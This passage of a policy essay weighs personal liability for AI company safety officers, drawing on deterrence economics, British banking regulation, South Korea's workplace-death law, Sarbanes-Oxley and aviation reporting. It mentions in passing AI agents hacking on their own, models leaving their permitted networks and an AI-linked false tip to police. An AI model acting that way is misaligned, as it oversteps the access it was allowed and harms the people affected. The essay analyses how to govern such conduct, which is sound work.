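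Mistakes by courts and regulators raise the fine needed to deter. If they would also punish a careful officer 4% of the time, breaking the rule raises the chance of punishment only from 4% to 10%, and the fine has to exceed $833 million ($50 million ÷ 0.06). Delay also weakens the threat, since most people care less about a fine in five years than about a bonus this year.

British fines are far smaller than this. In most cases the FCA starts from at most 40% of a person's relevant income, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA signals tougher approach to individual fines in enforcement shake-up*, although it can raise the figure for deterrence and has proposed making clear that it may do so for wealthy people. The FCA acted in two of the 30 cases that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer counted. If that rate is a rough guide to the chance of a fine, the expected fine for someone in Abarca's position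 is one-fifteenth of his £81,620, or about £5,400, which is two and a half days of his pay.

That comparison makes the threat look weaker than it is. A senior manager under investigation also faces years of worry, legal bills and perhaps the end of a career, and a ban is far worse than most fines. Abarca stood to gain nothing from the failure. He only avoided the trouble of asking a supplier difficult questions, and a modest penalty may be enough to make someone ask them. Under the formula, the threat is weakest against an executive who knowingly gambles for a fortune. The threat may not work at all against one who sincerely believes that a reckless rival will build the same model if they wait, because any fine will look small beside that.

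### When the company's own discipline is not enough

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes already has a reason to make its staff careful. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state may still have reason to punish employees as well, because a company can do little more than dismiss them, withhold their pay or sue them for what they own, and these penalties may be far smaller than the harm employees could cause.

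In their example, an accident does $500,000 of damage. Its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort but reduces the expected damage from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is worthwhile. The employee will take the job only if it leaves them with at least $30,000 on average. After an accident, the company can at most withhold the wage, but the state can also impose a fine of $100,000.

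| | No fine | Fine of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage, paid if there is no accident, that would make up for taking care | $32,323 | $33,333 |
| What a careful employee would get on average at that wage, after the cost of care | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| What a careless employee would get on average at that wage | $31,030 | $28,000 |
| The employee's choice | Careless | Careful |
| Wage the company actually pays if there is no accident | $31,250 | $33,333 |
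| The company's average cost, including damages | $50,000 | $38,000 |

Without the fine, an employee gains about $1,000 by being careless, so the company expects carelessness and offers a wage of only $31,250, which is enough to attract a careless employee. With the fine, the employee is $2,000 better off taking care. The company then has to pay a higher wage to make up for the effort of taking care and the risk of the fine, but it still saves $12,000 because there are fewer accidents. In this model, companies should therefore want the state to be able to fine their employees.

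The model assumes that the company can pay for the harm, which may not be true of an AI catastrophe. If a company has $100 billion in assets and its AI system has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and it would rather run the risk than spend $3 billion on safeguards that would remove it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in American nuclear power, where the law caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, although an accident could do more damage than the cap covers.

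An officer's savings won't cover the other $900 billion, so a personal penalty here is meant to give someone inside the company a reason to insist on the safeguards. But that officer will be resisting the employer. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the officer and the employer both benefit from more care, whereas this company would do better with an officer who didn't insist on the safeguards, and might pay well for one.

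Prison is the usual answer when a person cannot pay a large enough fine. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat it as second-best, because prisons are expensive and society loses the prisoner's work. Polinsky and Shavell add that the threat costs little if it applies only to people who fail to take proper care, since most will then take care and stay out of prison. This works only if courts can recognise proper care, which will be difficult while experts disagree about what a model can do.

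### Why it is better to penalise the breach

A penalty that applies only after a catastrophe may also be impossible to enforce, because there may be nobody left to punish or no working court to impose it. Even a lesser disaster could bankrupt the company, and the people who made the decision may have left years before. Because catastrophes are rare, an executive can also break the rules many times and see nothing happen.

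Suppose a manager will get a $2 million bonus for releasing a model on time, but can meet the deadline only by skipping a required test. Skipping the test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, and the courts would punish the manager in half of such cases. The chance of a penalty is then one in 2,000, so the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to outweigh the bonus. Now suppose that an auditor compares the framework with the test records every year and spots a missing test nine times out of ten. A fine of a little over $2.2 million would then be enough, and the company might be able to collect it by canceling some of the manager's unvested shares.

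This is the best economic argument for attaching personal penalties to thresholds. It works only for limits an auditor can check, such as a test deadline, a required signature or a waiting period before a model is used. Personal penalties also give companies another reason to write vague limits. The fines should stay moderate, because a manager who risks losing everything over a late test has a strong reason to hide it.

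### Insurance and indemnity

A penalty loses much of its effect if someone else pays it. British financial regulators forbid firms to pay or insure against fines that the regulators impose on employees. American companies have more freedom. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, generally lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, and in many cases fines, if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. The company can also buy insurance for liabilities that it could not lawfully cover directly, though policies commonly exclude proven fraud.

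Polinsky and Shavell would allow insurance and indemnity as long as the officer's liability and the company's add up to the whole harm, because the company will then weigh the benefit of protecting its staff against the extra accidents. A company that cannot pay for the whole harm has no such reason to limit the protection it promises, so a ban on reimbursing fines makes more sense for AI than for most industries. The company should still pay legal costs, because an officer who has done nothing wrong may need several years of expensive advice to establish it. The officer could perhaps have a duty to repay them if a court finds that he or she acted knowingly.

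Companies can get round a ban on reimbursing fines by paying the officer more from the start. But in Polinsky and Shavell's example, the higher wage doesn't weaken the fine's deterrent effect, because the employee still loses $100,000 by having an accident. Reimbursement afterwards would remove that loss.

### Who would take the job?

Few people understand frontier models well enough to hold this post, and nearly all of them could earn very high pay in jobs with less personal risk. A company can pay an officer to accept some of that risk. An officer with a 1% chance each year of being wrongly fined $5 million should want at least $50,000 a year in extra pay, and more if they dislike risk. An AI company can easily afford that. Compensating someone for the risk of wrongful imprisonment is much harder, and the candidates who worry about it most may be the careful people the company needs. Those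 who accept the post could be overconfident or have little to lose.

Polinsky and Shavell also warn that people who fear a mistaken verdict may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities. An AI officer might refuse every release that carried any risk. Some would welcome that, but a board would soon find a way to replace the officer. The best protection is probably a penalty that depends on fault, together with a written record. An officer who asked for the evidence, noted their doubts and used the powers they had should be safe from penalty even if the model later does harm, because a sensible candidate would turn the post down without that assurance.

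### The 2026 debate

Calls for personal liability grew after the AI break-ins of summer 2026. One came from Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who co-founded a hair-growth supplement company. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) recalls that being legally responsible for the supplements kept him awake at night and made him worry about dangers that were not on the safety checklist. He would hold AI leaders personally liable for knowingly releasing a seriously risky system, underfunding their safety teams or ignoring their warnings, or hiding problems from regulators and the public, but not for every failure. One founder's memory of his own good conduct is weak evidence, but his position is notable because he has invested in companies whose leaders would face this liability.

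A September column on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, goes further and proposes prison for the heads of AI companies if they press ahead without appropriate safeguards. It compares them to drunk drivers. The comparison is useful because the law penalises drunk drivers even if they have not hit anyone. But drink-driving laws also set a blood alcohol limit, which police can measure with a device. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that a company's safeguards were not "appropriate".

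The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agrees with David Sacks that liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's AI task force warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", but did not specify the consequences.

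Existing law may be of limited use. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two proposals to address this. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. An offence modelled on *Park* would also avoid the problem of proving intent, since it would depend on an executive's authority and not on what the model or anyone else intended.

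*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill the Future of Life Institute published in July, makes the fullest case for holding the company liable whether or not it was careless. The bill would apply when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The developer would have to pay even if the model had acted unexpectedly. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the company controls the evidence. This is a serious objection to any system that depends on finding fault, including the British one, where a regulator with legal powers needed five years to conclude a case about one letter. Company liability also avoids making an individual the scapegoat and lets the company decide how to discipline its staff.

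As in the trillion-dollar example, the bill gives a company little reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for. The bill also would not apply to a skipped test or a false tip that did no great harm. Increasing the penalties on the company may even backfire. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a whole firm can discourage it from monitoring its own people, at least in professional firms such as accounting firms.

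Polinsky and Shavell proposed using both kinds of liability. The company pays for any harm, however careful it was, and the employee is penalised only for failing to take proper care. Victims then don't have to prove what went on inside the company, and an officer who did the job well faces no penalty. For AI, a legislature would also need to penalise some breaches that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a skipped test. It could impose moderate fines on the officer for these, and reserve prison for people who knowingly lie about a breach or order others to ignore one.

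## What happened elsewhere when individuals were made answerable

Several countries have made individuals answerable for long enough that researchers can look for effects. British regulators have surveyed the banks under their Senior Managers Regime. South Korea has punished the heads of companies for workplace deaths under a law in force since 2022, and the government publishes the number of deaths every quarter. In the United States, economists have compared banks with strong and weak risk officers, and have studied what happened after executives had to sign for their company's accounts. There is fairly good evidence that a powerful risk officer helps, but much weaker evidence that personal penalties do.

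### What British banks told their regulator

The fullest official study of the British regime is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. It also interviewed practitioners, polled its own supervisors and reviewed its records.

Of the senior managers who replied, 94% thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, as did 96% of firms. When asked about themselves and their immediate colleagues, 83% of senior managers saw an improvement and 14% saw no change. The answer about handovers, which 94% of firms thought had improved, may be the most believable. A firm can check whether a departing manager left proper notes more easily than it can judge something as vague as "behaviour".

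Half the firms also thought the industry had become more averse to risk. A regulator may want that after a financial crisis, but some firms attributed it partly to uncertainty about what they had to document, and turning down a sound loan for that reason doesn't make anyone safer. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and also found more caution, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

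The people answering these surveys had reasons to hold back criticism. The PRA acknowledged that a regulator should be careful when interpreting a survey of the firms it regulates. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, pointed out that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions. Candour is the main problem, rather than sample size, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 quite well. Everyone Reid interviewed asked to remain anonymous because the subject was so sensitive, and it is hard to believe that firms felt freer to complain to the regulator itself.

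The PRA's own records are less encouraging. A firm must notify the regulator when it disciplines a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, whether by formal warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. There were about 7,850 senior posts, and the PRA received 16 of these notices in about four and a half years, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA thought the number looked modest. Perhaps senior bankers behave extremely well, but firms may also have been reluctant to discipline them or to report it.

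The evidence on bonuses is similar. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events for which they cut the variable pay of somebody responsible. However, the rules on cutting bonuses are older than the regime, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything to them.

The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is encouraging because the survey did not depend on what firms told their regulator, and junior staff have less reason to make the regime look good. But the group of employees surveyed changed over the period, and the board did not survey similar staff outside the regime, whose opinion of their bosses might also have improved.

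Such a comparison was possible because banks came under the regime in March 2016, while most of the firms that only the FCA regulates, such as asset managers and financial advisers, joined in December 2019. Researchers could have tracked misconduct in both groups between those dates. The comparison would have been rough, since asset managers are not much like banks, but it would have shown whether banks improved faster. The PRA's evaluation left out the firms that joined later. For *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener interviewed people who had put the regime into practice or were working under it, so their evidence is also informed opinion rather than a measured outcome.

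The reforms of 2025 and 2026 do not settle the matter either. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposed lightening the regime, drawing on responses to a public call for evidence. Firms can report quite accurately what the paperwork costs them, but those figures don't show how much misconduct the regime prevents.

### American banks with powerful risk officers

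The best measured study of a named officer deals with the chief risk officers of American banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed banking groups that together held 78% of the assets in the American banking system in 2007. They went through the groups' annual filings from 1994 to 2009 and scored each one every year on six things:

- whether it had a chief risk officer for the whole group
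- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

They combined the six into an index, using a statistical method that sets the weights from the data instead of leaving the choice to the researchers. They then compared the index with tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the typical bank in the study, the fall was 4.7%.

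Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 did better in the financial crisis. Each additional standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in a bank's index went with 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction in tail risk was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. A reduction of that size would turn the typical fall of 4.7% into one of 4.1% to 4.4%. The largest estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which is reassuring because it removes the effect of any lasting difference between banks, such as a cautious tradition.

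The risk officer may not have caused the caution. A frightened board may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year, even if the officer did nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that this could not explain the whole result, but they accept that it is very hard to separate the officer's effect from the board's. Another of their findings adds to the doubt. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management afterwards any more than other banks did, so a bank's attitude to risk seems hard to change. Banks with a high index also appeared at first to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed more fully for the size of the bank.

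Even so, the figures suggest that having a chief risk officer is not enough. Only 40% of these banks had one in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, yet the crisis still happened. Across the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases. The study treats it as a serious possibility that banks may appoint risk managers to satisfy their supervisors and give them no real power. Its results suggest that the officer's standing matters, as does having a board committee that meets often and understands the business, but a single index cannot show which of these helped most.

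None of the six items measures personal liability, so the study is evidence for giving the officer rank, pay and access to the board, but not for fining anyone.

### South Korea's law on workplace deaths

South Korea has gone much further. Its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021; English text by the Korea Legislation Research Institute) aims to prevent deaths by punishing the people at the top, including business owners and "responsible managing officers" who cause casualties by neglecting their safety duties. The act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and for construction projects worth more than 5 billion won (about $3.4 million). It has applied to smaller ones since January 2024, but businesses with fewer than five employees remain exempt.

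South Korean workplaces were getting safer long before the act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that fatal accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. The number of deaths fell from 1,476 to 828 over the same period, or a little under 3% a year. After the act, annual deaths fell from 644 in 2022 to 605 in 2025, or about 2% a year, according to Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026). The later figures leave out deaths in which the employer clearly broke no law, so only the speed of the fall is comparable. On that rough measure, the improvement did not speed up in the act's first few years.

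Workplace deaths then fell sharply in 2026. The table shows deaths in the first nine months of each year, using labour ministry figures reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) and Segye Ilbo's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나*.

| Deaths, January to September | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more employees, or larger construction projects | 194 | 182 | 143 |
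| Fewer than 50 employees, or smaller projects | 249 | 275 | 223 |
| All | 443 | 457 | 366 |

Businesses with fewer than five employees are exempt from the act, so comparing them with covered businesses is a simple check on whether the act was responsible for changes in deaths. In 2025 the comparison suggested that the act was working. Deaths rose by 27 at exempt businesses but by only 26 at all businesses with fewer than 50 employees, so they fell by one at the covered businesses in that group. *Workplace deaths hit record low in first half of year* (Jeong, 2026) reports that in the first six months of 2026, however, deaths fell by 23.9% at exempt businesses and by 17% at all those with fewer than 50 employees. This implies a fall of only about 10% at businesses with 5 to 49 employees. The threat of punishment under the act is very unlikely to explain the larger fall at businesses it doesn't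 cover.

There are other explanations for the drop in deaths. The ministry credited the drop in early 2026 to more inspections and closer work with local governments, especially at small and dangerous workplaces, according to The Korea Herald's *Workplace deaths hit record low in Q1, driven by small businesses* (2026). The building industry had also shrunk, which left fewer workers at risk of falls. Bizhankook reports that construction starts fell by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024. The ministry replies that the number of sites has risen, even though the number of workers has fallen. But while construction deaths fell by 28.5% in the first nine months of 2026, deaths in manufacturing, which is covered by the same act, rose by 10.9%, partly because of a factory fire that killed 14 people and an explosion that killed five.

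Deaths fell by 7.1% in 2023. Kim (2024) reported that some analysts credited the act with the fall, but that government officials would not.

### A study that allows for the trend

In a 2026 article for the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee tried to separate the act's effect from everything else that changed over the same period. They used national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023 and a method called difference-in-differences. Because the act reached smaller businesses two years later, they could compare the change at businesses under the law with the change at businesses outside it. If the death rate fell by 10% in the first group and 8% in the second, for example, the law could account for at most the extra two percentage points.

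There was no statistically significant national fall in injuries or deaths. Disease rates did fall in construction, and the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But many occupational diseases take years to develop, so it is doubtful that a law in force for two years caused a sudden improvement.

Two years is a short time for a company to rebuild its safety systems. The smaller businesses also knew that the act would apply to them in 2024. If they started preparing early, the gap between the two groups would shrink and the study would understate the act's effect. Small and large businesses also differ in ways that can change from year to year. The result is best read as ruling out a large, quick fall in deaths, but not a small or slow one.

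Researchers and officials disagree about where deaths have fallen. In August 2025 the head of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, said there had been no significant fall except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees (The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*). Three months later a law professor told Korea JoongAng Daily that tough sanctions seemed to have reduced deaths at large companies but could not by themselves reduce them at small ones. If the act had greatly reduced deaths in either group, they would probably agree on which one.

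### Whom the Korean courts punished

The results may have been weak because the punishments were slow and light. The research service looked at all 1,252 cases under the act and found that 73% were still under investigation. Of the defendants who had received a verdict, 10.7% were acquitted, compared with 3.1% in ordinary criminal cases. Courts suspended 85.7% of the prison sentences, and the average fine was 72.8 million won, or about $49,000. In the first two years, courts convicted in all 22 cases they decided but sent only three chief executives to prison, according to The Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*.

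Enforcement has since increased. Herald Business reports that the number of people indicted rose from 12 in 2022 to 185 in 2025, and that courts sentenced 100 people in 2025, up from 28 in 2023. The large fall in deaths came the following year. This timing does not prove much, because inspections increased at about the same time and the exempt businesses improved as well. Supporters of the act could still fairly argue that executives only began to take it seriously once they saw others in court.

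Punishment also did not always reach the top. In February 2026 a court cleared Sampyo Industrial of breaking the act, though it fined the company 100 million won under an older safety law. The court convicted four less senior officials of negligence and gave the headquarters safety manager a suspended sentence of two years (The Asia Business Daily's *Court*). They may well have deserved it, but the act was meant to make people at the top answer for such deaths.

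The research service wanted faster investigations, sentencing guidelines and clearer rules on what a company's safety management system must contain. Vague rules may partly explain the high acquittal rate, because an inadequate safety system is harder to prove than a missing guard rail.

Other critics think the law punishes the wrong thing. In 2022, soon after the law took effect, someone in the industry complained in The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* that everyone on site was busy with paperwork to protect the chief executive. That is one anecdote, but it fits what some British banks reported about documentation. *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses a mathematical model of executives and workers to make a more general argument. In the model, tougher liability for executives does not guarantee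 fewer accidents, because the result also depends on how much control executives have over what workers do.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has come round to a similar view. Segye Ilbo reports that in October 2026 he told ministers that punishing people after an accident has little effect. He wanted strong penalties for failing to take precautions, and thought the burden should fall on the company that profits from skipping them. That month parliament passed a bill to fine companies up to 5% of their operating profit if they break safety rules and three or more workers die within a year (The Korea Times' *Nat'l Assembly passes bill introducing profit-based penalties over workplace deaths* (2026)). The fine moves the burden to the company, but it still applies only after workers die, so it is not quite the preventive penalty Lee described.

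### Whether signing made American accounts more honest

American executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, so researchers have a long record to study. They usually look at either the share price or how much of a company's reported profit depends on accounting judgments, such as when to record a sale. The share price should rise if investors think a signature makes the figures more trustworthy. Accounting judgments matter because managers who want to make the figures look better tend to do it through them.

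Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, describes a study in which Bruce Haslem of Florida State University and his colleagues found that investors were mostly unmoved when executives certified their companies' accounts. Haslem's explanation was that investors had already worked out which companies had good accounts and which had bad ones. The test is sensible but narrow, because a signature could make an executive more careful without telling investors anything they didn't expect.

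Banks were an exception. The shares of 42 banking groups tended to rise when their executives certified the accounts in 2002, and they rose more at banks whose business was harder for outsiders to understand. Analysts' forecasts for those banks also varied less over the following year. Certification may therefore be more useful when outsiders can see very little, as is the case with an AI company's tests. But 42 banks in one unusual summer, soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, are limited evidence for this.

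The evidence on the accounts themselves is mixed. *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management* examined accounting judgments around the time of the first certification order and found that the order reduced manipulation, particularly the kind that inflates profits rather than hides them. The result held under one common method of estimating manipulation but not under another. Other work on the Act as a whole has found less manipulation overall, but no sign that the Act restrained companies with poor results, which have the strongest reason to cheat, from inflating their profits. In all this research, the effect of the signature is also hard to separate from other changes, because the same Act brought in new rules for auditors and boards, and company accounts were under closer scrutiny after the scandals.

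Pozner, Mohliver and Moore made a neater comparison, though they studied section 404 of the Act, which covers checks on financial controls, rather than the signature. Companies below a certain size are exempt from section 404. Companies just under and just over the line are much alike, so a difference between them probably comes from the rule. When companies had to correct their accounts, the exempt ones were more likely to replace their chief executive, but not their finance chief, who has far more to do with the figures. The researchers concluded that the exempt companies were making a visible gesture because they could not point to the official checks to reassure people. Critics who worry about scapegoats usually imagine a junior safety officer taking the blame for the boss. These companies replaced the boss, but their choice seems to have had as little to do with who was responsible as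 the scapegoating those critics fear.

### How much of this applies to AI

The table sets out the main results and their weaknesses.

| Evidence | What the researchers compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA, British banks and insurers | Opinions of 120 firms, with no group outside the regime | 94% of senior managers saw better behaviour, and half of firms saw more risk aversion | Firms were answering their own regulator |
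| Ellul and Yerramilli, 72 American banking groups | Banks with stronger and weaker risk management, over 16 years | Tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower for each standard deviation on the index | Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers |
| Park and colleagues, Korean workplaces | Businesses inside and outside the act, before and after it | No significant national fall in injuries or deaths | Only two years under the act |
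| Yeager, American certification | Investors' response to certified accounts | No clear effect | Investors may have known already |
| Pozner and colleagues, American companies correcting their accounts | Companies just above and below a legal exemption | Exempt companies replaced more chief executives but not more finance chiefs | Not a test of personal certification |

All these researchers had plenty of data. Korea has about 600 workplace deaths a year, banks have daily share prices, and listed companies publish quarterly accounts. Serious AI incidents are much rarer, so it is very difficult to find out whether naming an officer prevents them. If it cut serious incidents by a fifth, researchers would need records of about 170 incidents before the change, and an equally long period afterwards, to have even a 50% chance of telling the improvement from luck. Korea has that many workplace deaths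 in three and a half months, but an industry with five serious AI incidents a year would need about 35 years of records on each side of the change.

There are also only a few frontier AI companies. Park and her colleagues could compare thousands of businesses covered by the act with thousands outside it, whereas a new law would probably cover all the leading AI developers on the same day. If incidents then fell, nobody could easily tell whether the officers, better tools or more cautious customers had caused the drop.

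The older industries also had inspectors and settled standards. The Korean ministry cites inspections when it explains why fewer people are dying, and an inspector can see whether a scaffold has a rail. No inspectorate visits AI companies like this, and their standards for an adequate test are still changing. Without either, an officer facing a heavy personal penalty would be in much the same position as the executive in Park and Hahn's model who cannot control the workers. But the leading AI companies can afford nearly any precaution they decide to take, while small Korean businesses often lack the money and staff to make themselves safer, however much they fear the law.

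The findings on risk officers transfer best to AI companies, because a company can act on them without waiting for a regulator. It can make its accountable officer an executive, pay that person about as much as the heads of research and product, and have a board committee with technical experience meet often. Outsiders could score AI companies on these points from published documents, much as Ellul and Yerramilli did with banks. It would be harder to show that a high score prevents harm, because an AI company has no daily measure of danger like a bank's share price.

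Counting breaches is the nearest substitute for counting disasters. Late tests, missing safeguards and models that go outside their permitted networks are far more common than catastrophes, and a company can find them in its own records, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity tests. The number of recorded breaches may well rise at first, because an officer who has to answer for them will look harder for them, so counting should begin a year or two before the duty does. The Korean ministry's current figures start in 2022, the same year as the act, so they include no earlier year for comparison.

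## Whether personal accountability helps or harms safety culture

A company can count its breaches only if people report them, and naming an accountable officer could make staff more or less willing to do so. Whether people raise, hear and act on safety concerns depends largely on shared habits, known as safety culture, which an officer could change in several ways at once. An officer who will have to explain a failure may ask harder questions before a release. Engineers may find it easier to take a problem to one person who can fix it, or they may keep quiet to protect that person or themselves. People may also write more down, or choose their words with a future investigation in mind.

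Psychologists have run many experiments on how people think when they expect to have to explain their decisions, and the aviation industry has decades of experience with what makes staff report mistakes. There is much less evidence from AI companies.

### How having to answer affects judgment

In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had people read the evidence in a murder case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Those who read the incriminating evidence first were more inclined to think the defendant guilty than those who read it last. The difference disappeared when Tetlock told people beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict, but remained when he told them only after they had read all the evidence. The early warning seems to have changed how people took in the evidence, not just what they were willing to say about it.

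Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research and found that accountability could reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People thought most carefully when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted an accurate answer, had a good reason for asking, and cared more about how people reached a decision than about how it turned out.

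A company can easily meet some of these conditions, such as naming the officer before the tests begin. It is harder to have the officer answer to an audience whose views the officer doesn't know. An officer who reports to a chief executive with a launch date already set knows which answer the chief executive wants, and people in that position tend to give it because that takes less effort than working out the right one. A board committee is a better audience, provided its members don't share their opinions until the officer has finished the assessment.

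Someone who has committed to a decision usually responds to questions by defending it. An officer who signed off on a release will probably look for reasons that the decision was right, so somebody else should lead the review if the release goes wrong.

Thinking harder doesn't always improve judgment. In prediction experiments, people who were held accountable gave more weight to both useful and irrelevant details. A long risk report full of reassuring but irrelevant material might therefore mislead a conscientious officer more than a lazy one.

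The audience matters for evaluators too. In another experiment, people who had to defend the grade they gave their own essay graded themselves less generously, which is encouraging for an industry that does much of its own testing. But Klimoski and Inks found in 1990 that people rated someone's work more kindly when they expected to deliver the rating face to face. An evaluator who has to present bad results to the team that built the model is in much the same position. It would be better for the evaluator to report to the officer first and let the officer tell the team.

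Many of these experiments used students on short tasks with little at stake. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) is more realistic because its participants were staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to. Choosing an advertisement is very different from judging a frontier model, but people who judge models face a similar pressure. Anthropic's officer, for example, would have to disappoint close colleagues to stop a release.

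### Judging the decision or the result

Boards can judge an officer on the quality of the decisions or on whether anything went wrong. In 1992 Simonson and Staw had students put money into a product that then did badly, and gave them the chance to put in more. Students who expected to be judged on how they made the decision put in less additional money than those who expected to be judged on the result. Setting a minimum target beforehand, and changing course if the product missed it, also reduced further investment in the failing product. A safety threshold works much like such a target.

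In a later forecasting tournament that ran for about ten months, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be held accountable for their methods, their accuracy, both or neither. People accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than people accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for their methods passed on more useful knowledge to others.

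The forecasters learned fairly quickly whether they had been right. An officer who approves a model may never find out, because a reckless decision can turn out well for years. It therefore makes sense to judge release decisions by the process behind them, as the British test of reasonable steps does. But a board could also score the officer on smaller predictions it can soon check, such as when the next model will reach a threshold or how many jailbreaks outside testers will find in its first month. The board would then learn something about the officer's judgment before relying on it for a serious decision.

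### Just culture

Even an officer with excellent judgment can act only on what people say. Airlines have tried for years to solve this problem by building a just culture. FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol wants to spread an open incident reporting system across Europe* describes this as a culture in which staff who report an error or a close call face discipline only if they wilfully disregarded safety.

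Under a just culture, an AI company would not discipline an engineer who leaves a network connection open by mistake and reports it, but it would discipline one who switches off an alarm because it keeps delaying a test. The right response is less clear when an engineer skips a check that the whole team routinely skips. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a competent colleague in the same position would have done the same. If so, punishing the engineer would not fix the problem, and the manager who allowed the habit bears more responsibility.

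In principle, this fits well with having an accountable officer. The engineer can safely report the open connection, and the officer has to explain what the company did about it. The arrangement fails if the board counts every reported breach against the officer, because the officer is then better off when nobody reports any. A board should be much harder on an officer for a breach that staff reported and nobody fixed.

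### What happened in Denmark and the Netherlands

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. In 1998 there were half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007), and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. Talks on a new system began that year, and in 2001 parliament voted unanimously to change the law.

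The new system is compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. As SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains, the law gives pilots and air traffic controllers strict immunity for what they report, and makes it an offence to breach the promised confidentiality. Controllers must report within 72 hours to receive immunity, which does not cover accidents or deliberate sabotage. Failing to report is an offence, so not reporting became riskier than reporting.

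Two years after the law took effect in August 2001, a conference paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, described "a clear improvement in reporting". Writers on safety often repeat that reports to Denmark's air traffic control company rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Flying in Denmark can't have become sixty times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from people reporting things they had previously kept to themselves or not thought worth reporting.

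The Danish case is good evidence that people report more when they are protected. It is less clear which part of the law caused the increase, because Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the confidentiality together. Reports had earlier fallen after publicity, without any new punishment, so confidentiality probably mattered a good deal. That is a reason to keep companies' incident reports out of public records, as the AI laws of California and New York do, although this otherwise looks like a weakness in those laws. A company could partly reconcile openness with confidentiality by publishing the breach and withholding the name of whoever reported it.

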